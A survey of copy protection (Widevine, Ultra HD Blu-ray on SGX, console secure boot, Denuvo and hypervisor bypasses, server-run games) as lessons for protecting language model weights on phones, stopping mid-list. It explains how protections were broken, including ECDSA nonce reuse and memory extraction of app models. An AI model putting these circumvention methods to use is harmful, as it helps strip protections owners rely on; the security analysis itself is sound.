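L1 protects the decoded video as well as the key. *A First Look at Digital Rights Management Systems for Secure Mobile Content* (2023) notes that the chain of software an L1 phone verifies at startup must include the components that carry the decoded video. Otherwise an attacker could copy the video after it is decrypted, without needing the key.

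Patat and colleagues studied Widevine on four Android phones. Each device has a root key, which protects the delivery of a second key, which in turn protects the keys for individual films, so someone who has the root key can obtain all the others. The researchers recovered the L3 root key without undoing the obfuscation. They had worked out the order of Widevine's operations, so they knew at what point the software must load the root key, however well the surrounding code was disguised. They learned much of this from the L1 version, which relies on the TEE to guard its keys. The L1 code was not obfuscated, so anyone could read it, and it even contained debugging messages in plain English.

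The researchers reported their findings to Google and Netflix and gave them the extracted keys so that the companies could revoke them. They recovered keys only from L3. This supports their view that software-only protection is bound to break, but it is little guide to how long L1 would withstand a serious attack. There was also little public evidence on either level. Patat and colleagues blame the American ban on circumvention, which discouraged this kind of research until the authorities widened an exemption in 2018.

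The researchers also found that Netflix had left its audio unencrypted. The app used Widevine to protect the messages containing the download links, but Widevine returned the decrypted links to the app, where the researchers could read them. For about 12 hours, anyone with a link could download the soundtrack, even without a Netflix account. Netflix did not know about this until the researchers reported it. Six other services they checked, including Disney+ and Hulu, encrypted their audio properly.

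### Ultra HD Blu-ray and Intel SGX

Ultra HD Blu-ray is the closest precedent in film for keeping a secret in a customer's TEE. It arrived in 2015 with a new version of AACS, called AACS2. According to Batori's conference talk *Full AACSess*, AACS LA kept the new design secret and made manufacturers sign non-disclosure agreements. To play the discs on a PC, a customer needed Windows, CyberLink's PowerDVD software, and an Intel processor with SGX.

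PowerDVD shipped without AACS2 keys and downloaded them into SGX, the processor's protected area, after a check called remote attestation. In this check, the processor signs a statement about the code running in that area, using a key that is supposed to stay in the hardware. If the statement was valid, CyberLink's server accepted it as proof that genuine PowerDVD code was running there and sent the AACS2 keys.

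*SGX.Fail: How Stuff Gets eXposed* describes how researchers defeated this arrangement using an Intel laptop processor with a known flaw, Foreshadow. Intel had already issued a fix, but CyberLink accepted machines without it. The researchers extracted the processor's attestation keys, which let them sign false statements. They could then run CyberLink's code outside SGX, and the server, unable to detect this, sent them genuine AACS2 keys.

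The attestation keys leaked from the hardware, while the film keys came from CyberLink's own server. With the film keys, the researchers played an unmodified Ultra HD disc on a Linux computer without SGX. Batori presents this as the first demonstration of such a disc playing on an unofficial platform. The researchers also worked out the AACS2 design, which AACS LA had kept secret, and found it technically sound, but it failed because its security depended on SGX.

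The result matters for any scheme that sends a secret to customers' devices after an attestation check, and a model's authorization module might well need such a scheme. The scheme is only as safe as the weakest machine its server accepts, because an attacker can choose to buy that machine even if most customers have sound, up-to-date hardware.

CyberLink had a reason to accept unpatched machines. Intel's fixes reach a computer mainly through updates to its BIOS, the basic software that starts it, and each manufacturer has to prepare its own. Across the six manufacturers the researchers examined, the median delay between an SGX flaw becoming public and the update ranged from 25 days at HP to 125 days at Lenovo. The owner then had to install the update, which many people who only want to watch a film would find difficult. SGX.Fail considered it likely that PowerDVD would continue to accept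 unpatched machines.

AACS LA can still exclude leaked AACS2 keys from later discs. Between the two versions of the key block that the researchers compared, it has excluded one range of 1,000 software players. The researchers recommended that CyberLink give each small group of customers different keys, so that AACS LA could trace a leak to one group and block only that group. This would limit the damage from a broken TEE, but it would also lock out some innocent customers and leave older films exposed.

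Paying customers also lost out when the hardware changed. Intel removed SGX from its Core processors starting with the 11th generation, and computers with these chips cannot play Ultra HD Blu-ray discs, according to an Intel support note. Someone who replaced an old PC could therefore lose the ability to watch films they had bought, because the protection relied on a feature that neither they nor the studios controlled.

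### The analog hole

Even if the keys were perfectly protected, a film could still be copied, because the player has to show it. The viewer can record the screen with a camera and the speakers with a microphone. This gap is called the analog hole, since the picture and sound leave the digital system as light and air pressure. People often use the term for any method that records the output of a licensed player instead of breaking its encryption.

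In July 2006, before anyone had published an AACS key, people noticed that the Print Screen function in Windows could save a perfect copy of any frame from certain HD DVD and Blu-ray players. A program could have repeated this for every frame in a film, although no copy made that way seems to have surfaced, and later versions of the players blocked it. Keeping the video inside a TEE, as Widevine's L1 does, makes this kind of capture harder. HDCP encrypts the signal on its way to the display, but neither system protects the picture once it is on the screen.

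A recording of the film as it plays is not always a perfect copy. A camera loses detail and colour, and even someone who captures exact frames has to compress them again, because the player has already expanded the film to many times its size on the disc. Studios can reasonably value measures that force pirates to accept a worse picture. But a pirate needs to play the film only once to record all of the story, performances and dialogue, which make up nearly the whole product.

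A saved answer from a language model contains much less of the developer's work than a copied film contains of the studio's. It covers one question, so the person who saved it still needs the model for the next one.

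## Game consoles

AACS had to work on players from many manufacturers, and keys from the weakest of them decrypted everyone's discs. A console maker has far more control because it designs or commissions the processor, writes the operating system, approves the games and runs the online service. Consoles are therefore the hardest test of the claim that copy protection always fails.

Console makers have a strong reason to prevent copying. They often sell the hardware for less than it costs to produce and earn the money back on games, according to 3mdeb's *Platform Security Summit 2019 impressions. Part 1* (2019), which summarizes a talk by Microsoft's Tony Chen. A customer who buys the console but copies the games therefore costs the company money.

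### Secure boot

A console must refuse software its maker has not approved. The maker signs approved software with a private key, and the console checks the signature with a matching public key, which cannot produce new signatures. But an attacker could alter the software that does the checking.

Secure boot deals with this by making each program check the next. When the console starts, its processor runs a small program called the boot ROM, which the factory permanently wrote into the chip. The boot ROM checks the signature on a second program in ordinary storage and starts it only if the signature is valid. The second program checks a third, and so on until the operating system is running and can check the games.

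If someone finds a flaw in a late boot stage, the maker can send out a corrected version. But the old version still has a valid signature, so an attacker might reinstall it. Some consoles prevent this with fuses, tiny connections in the chip that an update can permanently blow. The boot code reads the fuses and rejects any version older than the minimum they record. Updates cannot fix a flaw in the boot ROM, however, and every later check depends on that ROM.

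### The original Xbox

Microsoft's first Xbox, released in 2001, started from a secret 512-byte block of code. Andrew Huang's *Keeping Secrets in Hardware* (2002) describes how this code used a 128-bit key to decrypt the next program, which was in a separate memory chip. Microsoft protected the key by never writing it to main memory and by putting a decoy boot program in the memory chip. The decoy had the wrong key and a slightly wrong cipher, and it confused Huang for a while.

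The weakness was the connection between the chip that stored the secret block and the processor that ran it. The block crossed this connection unencrypted every time the console started. Microsoft apparently assumed that the connection was too fast for anyone to read. Commercial equipment that could read it cost more than $25,000, but Huang designed a suitable circuit board in three weeks of spare time. Each board cost about $50, and he used one to recover the key. Every Xbox contained the same secret, so he needed to open only one.

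The cipher used the same key to encrypt and decrypt, and the console's only test of the decrypted program was whether a particular 32-bit number appeared near the end. Anyone with the key could read Microsoft's code, and anyone who also knew the number could write a replacement that the console would accept. Huang recommended a digital signature instead, because reading the public key from the console would not help an attacker. However, a full signature check probably would not fit in 512 bytes. Encrypting the connection was another option, but Huang estimated that this would increase the power needed to drive it more than tenfold.

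Someone else soon found a way to bypass the secret block without a key. The block began by running setup commands from the unprotected memory chip without checking them, so altered commands could make the console skip the decryption step.

Huang concluded that a company that ships secrets in its hardware should assume users will eventually learn them, perhaps quickly. An authorization module that contains the same secret on every phone would share the Xbox's weakness, because extracting the secret once would unlock the model for everyone.

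### The PlayStation 3

Sony's PlayStation 3 (PS3) went on sale in 2006, and its security lasted about four years. In December 2010 a group called fail0verflow explained at a conference how it had broken the console. The slides for that talk, *Console Hacking 2010* (bushing, marcan and colleagues, 2010), compare the PS3 with other consoles, phones and media players. The 11 other devices for which the slides give a time lasted between one day and 12 months before being broken.

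The PS3's security may have lasted longer because Sony originally let owners install Linux, so hobbyists who wanted to run their own software had no need to attack the console. By contrast, XboxDevWiki's *17 Mistakes Microsoft Made in the Xbox Security System* points out that the first Xbox used one security system to block Linux, unlicensed software and copied games, which gave three groups of people a reason to attack it.

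Sony left Linux out of a slimmer PlayStation 3 (PS3) in 2009. In 2010, after the hacker George Hotz used Linux to attack the console's lowest layer of software, Sony removed it from older consoles too. By the count of the hacking group fail0verflow, the PS3 was hacked within 12 months of being closed to Linux. This evidence comes from one console, and the group had its own reasons to argue for open hardware. But some of the flaws it found were elementary, which suggests that few capable people had looked for them earlier.

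The worst flaw was in how Sony signed its software. Its signature method, ECDSA, requires the signer to choose a new random number, *m*, for every signature and keep it secret. The signature is a pair of numbers, *R* and *S*. *R* is calculated from *m* in a way that is impractical to reverse, and *S* is

*S* = (*e* + *kR*) / *m*

where *e* is a number computed from the file and *k* is the private key. (The calculation uses remainders after division by a large fixed number, but the usual rules of algebra still apply.) Someone with the file and its signature knows *e*, *R* and *S*. That leaves one equation with two unknowns, *m* and *k*, so the private key is safe.

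Sony used the same *m* again and again. Two signatures then share the same *R* and give two equations in the same two unknowns. Subtracting one from the other removes *k*:

*S*₁ − *S*₂ = (*e*₁ − *e*₂) / *m*

This gives *m*, and substituting *m* into either equation gives the private key. The method would have been secure if Sony had used a new random number for each signature. Some proposed model locks have a related weakness, because they reuse random noise that should be new each time.

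The signatures were inside encrypted files, so fail0verflow had to decrypt the files first. The PS3 kept its decryption keys in an isolated part of the processor, much as a phone might keep them in a TEE. This did little to keep Sony's code secret, because anyone who controlled the operating system could send the isolated part an encrypted file and get back a decrypted copy. The group obtained the keys themselves through a separate bug in the code that loaded Sony's list of revoked software.

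Hotz published the console's root key a few days after the talk. The key could make any program appear to come from Sony, according to SiliconANGLE's *Cryptography fail for Sony Playstation 3* (2011). The design of the boot chain made it harder for Sony to recover. Bushing and colleagues list two early stages that Sony could not update, and five that it could update but, by its own specification, could not revoke.

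### The Xbox One

Microsoft released the Xbox One on 22 November 2013. Chen, who led its security work with the chip maker AMD, assumed that the console's owner could watch or replace anything on the circuit board, so the design trusted only the main processor chip. Chen (2019) says in the summary of the talk *Guarding Against Physical Attacks* that the console could not trust any data it read from flash storage, the hard drive or even working memory.

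The Xbox One's main chip includes a small security processor. Only code running on that processor can use the keys, according to Xbox One Research's *Platform Security processor (AMD PSP)*, a page by hobbyists who study the console. Each key is available only during the stage of startup that needs it. When the console loads a game, the chip decrypts it and encrypts it again under a different key before putting it in memory. Someone who taps the connection to memory, as Huang did on the first Xbox, therefore gets only encrypted data. This also stops attackers from copying decrypted programs from memory, as they did on PCs.

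Microsoft planned for some layers of the Xbox One's security to fail. According to Thinkst's *Hacking the Xbox One* (2026), it signed each layer separately and tied each to keys that changed between versions, so breaking one version did not let an attacker decrypt or run later ones. The boot ROM was the only layer without this protection.

The Xbox's layers of protection worked as intended during a partial break in 2024, when two researchers released an exploit called Collateral Damage for the Xbox One and its successors, the Series X and S. Wccftech's *Xbox Series X New Kernel Exploit Collateral Damage Released Online* reports that the exploit gave users control of the virtual machine that runs apps but did not allow piracy. Microsoft fixed the flaw and withdrew and blacklisted the app that the exploit relied on, according to Xbox One Research's *A few things have happened since the last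 news recap* (2024).

In March 2026, a little over 12 years after the Xbox One's launch, the security researcher Markus Gaasedelen presented a full break of the console at the RE//verse conference. His attack, called Bliss, disturbs the chip's power supply at precise moments so that the boot ROM skips some of its own protections. Semiconductor Engineering's *Breaking The “Unhackable” Xbox One* reports a success rate of about one in 10,000 attempts, reached after millions of runs to find the right settings.

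Bliss can run unsigned code at every level of the Xbox One, including the operating system and the layer beneath it, and can decrypt games and firmware, according to Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft’s ‘unhackable’ Xbox One has been hacked by 'Bliss'*. Microsoft cannot fix the flaw with an update because it is in the silicon. But the attack works only on the original 2013 model, not on the later Xbox One S and One X, according to Kotaku's *The ‘Unhackable’ Xbox One Has Finally Been Hacked, 12 Years After Release*. The attack also requires soldering. Nobody appears to have published a comparable break of the later models since.

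Microsoft had already replaced the Xbox One with the Series X and S in 2020, so the protection lasted through the years when the console earned most of its money, whereas AACS renewals lasted months at best.

### Strong design or weak motive

The Xbox One's protection may have survived partly because few people wanted to break it. Kotaku notes that the PlayStation 4 outsold the console by two to one, and Tom's Hardware points out that most Xbox One games are also available on PCs, often in better versions. Since 2016, an official Developer Mode has also let owners run their own apps and emulators (programs that imitate older consoles). Kotaku, following the YouTube channel Modern Vintage Gamer, thinks this probably removed much of the motive for hacking the console.

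Developer Mode cannot explain the first two years, though. Every other device with a known time in fail0verflow's comparison had been hacked within 12 months, some by people who only wanted to run Linux. The effort Bliss required also suggests the design was strong. Motive and design probably both mattered, but one console is too little evidence to say which mattered more.

Chen's 2019 summary, an industry account, describes both the Xbox One and the PlayStation 4 as uncracked after almost six years. But according to Kotaku, people considered the PlayStation 4 jailbroken (open to unapproved software) by 2016. The Xbox One is a counterexample to the claim that protection soon fails, but it does not show that consoles in general had become secure.

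More recent consoles have done worse. In September 2026 hackers released a jailbreak for the PlayStation 5 that works on almost every version of its system software and runs the latest games, according to TechSpot's *A new PS5 jailbreak works on almost every firmware version* (2026). *There's Only One Way the PS5 Jailbreak Wars Can End* (Barr, 2026) reports that Sony responded with an update that owners had to install to use online features, and released another within days. The threat of losing online play gives many customers a reason to accept such updates, but it matters little to people content to play copied games offline.

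AI may also have made attacks easier. Hackers reportedly used OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, to help jailbreak Nintendo's Switch 2, though Mirchandani (2026), in *Nintendo Switch 2 jailbreak breakthrough shows what AI can do*, stresses that the result is not a one-click hack. Attackers had no such help for most of the Xbox One's 12 years, so a similar design released today might not last as long.

### What a model supplier would control

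A company that puts its model on someone else's phone has much less control than Microsoft had.

| Protection | Microsoft's position with the Xbox One | An outside supplier's position on a phone |
|---|---|---|
| Secrets kept within one chip | Commissioned a custom chip from AMD | Depends on the chip and phone makers, who decide which apps may use the TEE |
| Encrypted memory | Built into the chip's design | Depends on the chip maker |
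| Updates | Could replace the whole system and block old versions | Can update its own app and model, but not the phone's boot code or TEE |
| Online services | Ran the network that players wanted to use | Can refuse service to altered phones, but a model that works offline gives users less to lose |
| Official access for hobbyists | Offered Developer Mode | Can offer a free model or a research licence |

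The supplier fully controls only the last of these. Apple is much closer to Microsoft's position because it makes the phone, the main chip and the model. Google is close on its Pixel phones, but Gemini Nano also runs on Samsung phones.

Microsoft also had an easier goal than protecting model weights. According to 3mdeb, it wanted an attack to cost more than ten games, or about $600. That threshold makes sense if every owner who wants free games must pay to alter their own console. The Bliss attack can decrypt a game, but the copy won't run on an unaltered Xbox, so most people would still need an altered console or a good emulator.

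Stolen model weights run on any computer with enough memory, so a single attack can supply everyone with a copy, as with a cracked PC program. A cost of $600 would do little to prevent that.

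## Denuvo and server-dependent PC games

Denuvo is an Austrian company whose software has protected many of the biggest PC games since 2014. It sells a delay before pirates crack a game and does not promise permanent protection. In its first months, the company acknowledged that "every protected game eventually gets cracked". An economist has estimated how much the delay is worth.

### A licence for one machine

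When a customer first starts a Denuvo-protected game, the game contacts a server, sends details that identify the PC's hardware, and receives a licence that works only on that PC. Notebookcheck describes the licence as a unique activation token stored on each buyer's system. Denuvo mixes its code with the game's, and protected parts of the game depend on the licence, so a cracker can't remove the protection just by deleting one check at the start.

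Heavy obfuscation hides where and how the game uses the licence. Denuvo converts parts of the program into instructions for a virtual machine, a processor that the protection simulates while the game runs. Someone reading the file must work out how this processor behaves before they can tell what those parts of the game do. Denuvo keeps the details secret, so most public descriptions come from crackers and journalists.

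As with other withheld keys, once a buyer's PC receives the licence, it holds a complete, working copy of the game. An attacker who buys the game must then make it work on other people's PCs. Tom's Hardware's *A brief history of Denuvo DRM and the new hypervisor bypass* distinguishes two ways to do this. A crack alters the game to remove or disable the protection. A bypass leaves the game mostly intact and gives the protection false responses from outside, much as an emulator imitates the dongle a program expects.

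### From months to minutes, and back

Crackers needed about a month to break the first Denuvo games in 2014, which was unusually long at the time. According to Tom's Hardware, a revised version then went unbroken for about a year and a half. In January 2016 the founder of 3DM, a Chinese cracking group, said it was close to giving up on *Just Cause 3* and warned that there might soon be no free games to play. But by October 2017 crackers were breaking new games within hours. In 2018 they bypassed the protection on *Hitman 2* three days before its official release, because some customers who had pre-ordered already had the game.

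Denuvo was most effective from 2020 to 2025, when the vast majority of protected games stayed uncracked and the rest were usually cracked only well after release. Apparently only two people were cracking it then, first someone called Empress and then someone called voices38. This makes it hard to judge how strong the protection was, because two people working slowly could not have cracked every new game even if each had been only moderately difficult.

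In December 2025 the group MKDev publicly demonstrated a bypass that needed much less work for each game. It uses a hypervisor, a program that runs beneath the operating system and controls what hardware information the software above it receives. The hypervisor intercepts Denuvo's checks and returns false information, so the game accepts a PC it should reject. By late April 2026 pirates had cracked or bypassed every Denuvo game except those for virtual reality, according to a cracking forum cited in PCGamesN's *Denuvo dealt major blow*. They had bypassed *Pragmata* two days before its launch.

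A bypass is worse for users than a full crack, though, because they have to turn off some of Windows' security features and give a stranger's software complete control of their PC. Pirates had a bypass for *Resident Evil Requiem* about an hour after release, but voices38 took 41 days to remove the protection, as Flores reports in *For The First Time, A Denuvo Game From 2026*. Full cracks then became faster too. In May voices38 cracked a Lego Batman game on the day it came out, which Flores describes as the year's first such case in *Lego Batman Is The First Day One Denuvo Game Cracked In 2026*. In September full cracks for six older games appeared over about two days, and Notebookcheck credited one to a second cracker, 0xZeOn.

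Irdeto, the company that owns Denuvo, promised stronger versions but said it would not move the protection beneath Windows. This is a handicap because a PC's owner can install something underneath both Windows and the game, whereas Microsoft controlled the lowest layer of the Xbox One. Kirigiri, who releases hypervisor bypasses, has argued that Denuvo will never detect them properly for this reason. An improved version held for a while in October 2026. *Star Wars: Galactic Racer* was still resisting hypervisor bypasses about two days after release, unlike most of the year's games, according to PlayGround.ru's *Irdeto улучшила защиту Denuvo в Star Wars*. In early December, however, a group called ARTIFACT released a bypass for a new Dragon Quest game the day the game came out, as PlayGround.ru's *ARTIFACT выпустили гипервизор-взлом Denuvo для Dragon Quest Monsters* reports.

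In September Denuvo also sued voices38, whose real name it did not know, over cracks for at least 26 games, according to VGC's *Denuvo sues game hacker for releasing ‘cracks’ for 26 games* (2026). The main group behind the hypervisor bypasses reportedly disbanded within two weeks, and a member cited legal action as a concern (TweakTown's *Piracy group behind hypervisor-based Denuvo bypasses disbands following Denuvo's lawsuit against voices38* (2026)). The suit had less effect on voices38. Sobiraj (2026), in *Denuvo versus voices38*, reports that Reddit refused to hand over information, and Discord and the game store Steam had nothing that identified the cracker. In late November Denuvo asked the court for more time, until 15 March, while voices38 continued to release cracks.

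### What twelve weeks are worth

These dates matter to a publisher only because of the sales it makes before a crack appears. *Revenue Effects of Denuvo Digital Rights Management on PC Video Games*, a 2024 study by William Volckmann, an economist at the University of North Carolina, estimates how much revenue is at stake. It covers 86 Denuvo games released on Steam between September 2014 and the end of 2022, according to heise's *Games*.

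Comparing cracked games with uncracked ones would be misleading if crackers favored either hits or failures. Volckmann therefore checked what predicted a quick crack, and found that price, genre, popularity and user ratings made no clear difference. Among games that interested crackers at all, the timing looked random, so Volckmann treated a crack somewhat like an experiment and attributed the later fall in sales to piracy.

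A crack in the first week reduced a game's total revenue by about 20%, compared with what it would have earned if Denuvo had held. A crack after six weeks cost about 5%, and one after 12 weeks almost nothing, according to WN Hub's *Study* (2024). Later cracks cost less mainly because most buyers have already bought the game by then. KitGuru's *Study shows Denuvo is only effective up to 12 weeks after release* puts the average loss at about 19% of each week's revenue once a crack is available. If that rate held throughout, a 5% total loss would mean that about a quarter of the game's revenue was still to come after week six.

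Suppose a game would earn $50 million if nobody cracked it. A crack in the first week would cost the publisher about $10 million, and a crack after six weeks about $2.5 million. Protection that lasts six weeks and then fails completely is therefore worth roughly $7.5 million more than protection that fails in the first week. Protection that lasts 12 weeks saves nearly the whole $10 million, so extending it to ten years would add almost nothing.

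Copy protection succeeds in this market if it delays a crack for long enough. By that standard, Denuvo failed with *Hitman 2* but succeeded with any game that stayed uncracked for three months, even if a perfect crack appeared the next day. Some publishers accordingly use Denuvo only temporarily. IO Interactive removed it from the Steam version of *007 First Light* two months after launch, according to TechSpot's *007 First Light drops Denuvo from Steam version* (2026). Volckmann recommended removing it after about three months because "there is little justification to employ Denuvo long-term", as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Publishers face 20% game revenue reduction if Denuvo DRM is cracked quickly*.

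The estimates are rough because publishers rarely release sales figures. Volckmann instead inferred changes in revenue from the number of new Steam reviews and, for single-player games, the average number of active players, both of which could change for reasons other than sales. News outlets also describe the 15% average differently. TechSpot reports it as the share of total revenue that Denuvo protected across the sample, while heise reports it as the average loss in the first 12 weeks after release.

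More importantly, the study compares cracked Denuvo games with uncracked ones, whereas a publisher deciding whether to buy Denuvo needs to compare selling the same game with and without it. An unprotected game might lose about as much to piracy as one cracked in the first week, but it would also avoid Denuvo's fees and keep the customers who refuse to buy games that use it. The sample also ends three years before the hypervisor bypass. Some people who would download a clean crack won't switch off their PC's security to use a bypass, so a bypass on release day may cost less than 20%.

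### Games that need a server

Denuvo's server does little after it issues a licence. A publisher can go further by running part of the game on a server, so that the customer never has the complete program. How much this protects the game depends on what the server actually does.

*SimCity*, a city-building game that Electronic Arts released in March 2013, needed a constant internet connection even for solo play. The servers were overloaded at launch, and many customers could not play for days. Lucy Bradshaw, the head of its developer, Maxis, said that the game moved a significant share of its calculations to the servers and that an offline version would take a lot of engineering. Players then noticed that a city kept running normally for about 20 minutes after they disconnected. One player removed the time limit and could play offline indefinitely, although saving a city and trading with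 neighbouring ones still needed the servers. Bradshaw later acknowledged that Maxis could have built an offline mode but chose not to because it did not fit the studio's vision of the game. Maxis released an offline mode a year after launch.

*SimCity*'s servers handled some functions, but the city simulation, which was the part people had paid for, ran on their own PCs. The connection requirement was therefore closer to a yes-or-no check than to keeping a necessary part of the program on the server.

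In an online role-playing game such as *World of Warcraft*, the server does far more. It decides how monsters behave and what treasure they carry, and it stores every player's character. The customer's program only draws the world and sends requests, so someone who copies it gets scenery with nothing happening in it. Volunteers have nevertheless written their own servers by studying the messages that pass between the game and the official servers, and filling in the rest from memory and guesswork. One of these, Nostalrius, had about 150,000 active players when it closed in 2016 under legal pressure from the game's owner, Blizzard. Players could evidently enjoy a replacement that didn't match the original exactly, just as a surrogate model can be useful without the original's weights.

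Streaming keeps the program off the customer's machine. The game runs in a data centre, which receives the player's button presses and sends back video. The customer has no copy to crack, and a recording of the video captures only one session. A thief can still steal the program by breaking into the company's systems, but the company no longer has to defend a copy in every home. However, it has to pay for the computers that run the game, and each button press has to reach the data centre before the player can receive video of the result.

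A developer could protect a language model in the same way, but would give up the benefits of running it on the device. Keeping only a small part of the model on a server would not help much, because a language model writes one word, or part of a word, at a time. If each required a 50-millisecond exchange with the server, the model could produce at most 20 a second. If the server had to correct the calculation in each of 28 layers, every word would take at least 1.4 seconds. These delays are a practical reason to put an authorization module in the phone's protected hardware.

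### What buyers pay

Online checks make a game depend on computers the player doesn't control. In November 2021, several Denuvo games stopped working, reportedly because one of the company's web domains had expired. According to Notebookcheck, when Linux users tried new versions of the software they use to run *Pragmata*, each version counted as another machine towards a limit of five, and some users had to wait 24 hours to play.

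Irdeto's response to the bypasses increased the burden on honest customers. In April 2026 Tom's Hardware reported that the publisher 2K and Denuvo had added a compulsory online check every 14 days to several games. VGC's *As hackers say they’ve cracked Denuvo DRM* lists *NBA 2K26* and *Marvel's Midnight Suns* among them. Buyers could previously stay offline for months if they didn't change their hardware. A shorter licence is a sensible defence against licence sharing, but soldiers or sailors who bought the game may not have a connection every fortnight.

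Players have also complained for years that Denuvo slows games down, which the company denies. In one of the better tests, Digital Foundry, which measures game performance, found that a pirated copy of *Resident Evil Village* ran significantly better than the official one. However, the pirates had removed protection made by the game's publisher, Capcom, which Denuvo was guarding, so the test could not show which of the two caused the slowdown. Capcom later changed how the game used Denuvo, and the official version then performed as well as the pirated one. Careless integration can evidently slow a game down more than the protection requires.

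The most serious drawback of server-dependent games is that customers lose them when the company switches its servers off. Ubisoft released the racing game *The Crew* in 2014 and closed its servers in March 2024, after which nobody could play it, even alone. The closure prompted a campaign called Stop Killing Games, whose petition to the European Union collected more than a million signatures. Google closed its streaming service, Stadia, in January 2023, and customers lost every game they had bought there, though Google refunded them. A locked model with its authorization module on the device could avoid this problem if the module does not need to contact its maker.

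### Do model weights lose value as fast as games?

Copy protection that delays attackers for three months suits a product that earns most of its money in that time. Small general-purpose models go out of date quickly. Google released its open Gemma 3 models in March 2025 and had moved on to Gemma 4 by 2026. The research group Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models able to run on a single gaming graphics card matched the world's best models of six to 12 months earlier.

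Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, found that the best ratio of ability to size among openly available models doubled about every three and a half months. At that rate, a model with fewer than 400 million parameters could match a 4-billion-parameter model from a year earlier. A year after a thief extracted the larger model, a much smaller free model could replace it. However, the trend comes from benchmark scores, and a small model that matches a larger one on standard tests may still be worse at unusual tasks.

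Even so, model developers would need a longer delay than game publishers. If free models take six to 12 months to catch up, a lock would have to last two to four times as long as the 12 weeks that matter for a game. Epoch AI compared small models with the best of any size, so the gap between a private phone model and its free equivalent could well be shorter. A developer also might not know whether someone had broken the lock. Game crackers announce their work, usually on the same day, but a competitor that extracted a model would have good reason to keep it secret.

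Specialised models can keep their value for much longer. For example, a company might train a model for a melanoma-detection app on 200,000 hospital photographs, each matched to a laboratory result. Better general models will appear every few months, but they won't have been trained on those photographs. A rival would have to collect similar ones, which could take years, or steal the weights. The company may also replace its model slowly, because a medical product can need new testing and approval after a change. Delaying theft of the weights by 12 weeks would therefore be worth little to the company. If the model has memorised details of individual patients, as sometimes happens with training data, those patients will still want them kept private long after the company has stopped selling the app.

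## Models on phones: encrypted files and protected hardware

A company that wants to keep its melanoma model private would probably start by encrypting the file. Many app developers have not done even that, and researchers have often recovered encrypted models from the phone's memory. The next step is to run the whole model inside a trusted execution environment (TEE). This used to be far too slow, but newer designs have removed most of the delay. Their guarantees still exclude physical attacks, which a phone's owner can attempt by opening the phone.

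### Models inside ordinary apps

*Mind Your Weight(s)* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2020) examined 46,753 Android apps from Google Play and two Chinese app stores. It found 1,468 that contained models, and 602 of those (41%) left them unencrypted, so anyone who unpacked the app got the model. On Google Play, only 26% of the apps with models encrypted them, compared with 59% and 66% in the two Chinese stores. The difference may partly reflect where the models came from. Many developers bought face-recognition software from specialists such as SenseTime, which had more to lose from copying. Over 79% of the apps that used SenseTime's framework had encrypted models.

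The researchers then ran apps with encrypted models on their own phone and searched its memory with widely available tools. They report that 66% of the protected apps leaked their models this way. Some suppliers had encrypted their model files several times, or encrypted the program code as well, but a readable copy still appeared in memory when the app used the model. Sun and colleagues deliberately kept the attack simple, so a more skilled attacker would probably have done better.

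One successful extraction could affect many companies. The researchers found that 18 extracted models were used in 347 apps. The most widely shared encrypted model, which checks that a face on camera is live and not a photograph, was in 81 apps. In 60 cases, different companies used the same model licence, including one shared by 12 companies, which suggests that some people were already copying commercial models.

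These were mostly small recognition models, and the study is now six years old. *DEMISTIFY* (2024) still found developers' protections insufficient. In it, Huang and colleagues describe an automated tool that finds, extracts and reuses models from apps at scale. They also report that researchers have rebuilt models that developers had compiled into program code, leaving no separate model file to copy. But they consider theft far from trivial when a developer uses custom encryption and an unusual framework, because the attacker must first work out what to look for. Such obscurity can delay an attacker, much as Denuvo's does, but the developer has to redo it once someone has understood it.

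Apple offers app developers a standard way to encrypt models through Core ML, its software for running them. The model stays encrypted in storage, and the app fetches a key from Apple's servers the first time it loads the model. The system then decrypts the model in memory, where an attacker could still find it using the method of Sun and colleagues.

Google's and Microsoft's developer documentation deals more with risks other than the copying of model weights. AICore, the Android service that runs Gemini Nano, keeps each app's requests separate and has no direct internet access, which protects the user's data. Microsoft has required developers to obtain a token before their apps can use Phi Silica. The token controls which apps may call the model, but it isn't designed to hide the weights from the computer's owner.

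### Why whole-model protection was slow

Arm TrustZone divides a phone's processor into a normal side, which runs Android and ordinary apps, and a secure side for sensitive tasks such as storing keys. The normal side cannot read the secure side's memory, so a model that ran entirely on the secure side would never appear in the normal-side memory that Sun and colleagues searched.

Memory is the first obstacle. The secure side typically has 10 to 32 MB (Moon, Kim and colleagues, 2025, *ASGARD*). Llama 3 8B, an openly available language model with 8 billion parameters, needs about 8 GB even at one byte per parameter. A phone maker could reserve that much permanently, but *FlexServe* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that a phone with 16 GB was already using 8.83 GB just after it started. In the same paper, reserving 8 GB for the model on a test computer cut the speed of a database running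 on the normal side by 43%.

Borrowing the memory when needed is slow too. TrustZone can protect only a few regions, often eight, and each must be one unbroken block, so the system has to move whatever is in the way. On the test computer, with half the memory in use, borrowing 8 GB took 6.44 seconds, compared with 0.56 seconds for an ordinary request.

The second obstacle is the neural processing unit (NPU), the part of the chip designed for running models. Phone makers usually assign it to the normal side because camera and photo apps need it, so the secure side has only the general-purpose processor. For a prompt of 128 tokens (words or parts of words), Wu and colleagues measured 30.06 seconds of calculation on the general-purpose processor and 1.94 seconds on the NPU.

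Published estimates of the total slowdown vary widely because they measure different things. Papers on splitting models often cite a slowdown of about 50 times and attribute it to the limited computing speed inside a TEE. *LoRO* (Xiong, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports an average of 112 times for models run entirely in a TEE. It attributes delays of this size to paging, in which the system must keep moving data in and out of secure memory because the data does not all fit.

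Losing the NPU slows a model much more when it reads the prompt than when it writes the answer. A model reads the whole prompt at once, which suits an NPU, but writes its answer one token at a time, which leaves much of the NPU idle. *TZ-LLM* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) found that an NPU made Llama 3 8B 12.5 times faster at reading the prompt but only 1.3 times faster at writing the answer. Without the NPU, a user would mostly notice a long wait for the first word, which was nearly three minutes with a 512-token prompt.

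Isolation itself slows models much less than these figures suggest. On server processors with plenty of protected memory, *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) found that running whole Llama 2 models in a TEE reduced throughput by less than 10% and increased delays by less than 20%. Models ran slowly on phones mainly because the secure side had so little memory and computing power.

### Bringing the accelerator inside

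To use the NPU safely, a system must let it read the secret weights while it runs the protected model, and keep everything else on the phone from reading them. The system must also clear any weights from the NPU before ordinary apps use it again.

ASGARD does this with a protected virtual machine. Denuvo's attackers put a hypervisor beneath Windows to deceive the software above it. Here the phone maker controls the hypervisor, and the owner's operating system is the software it restricts. The process has five steps:

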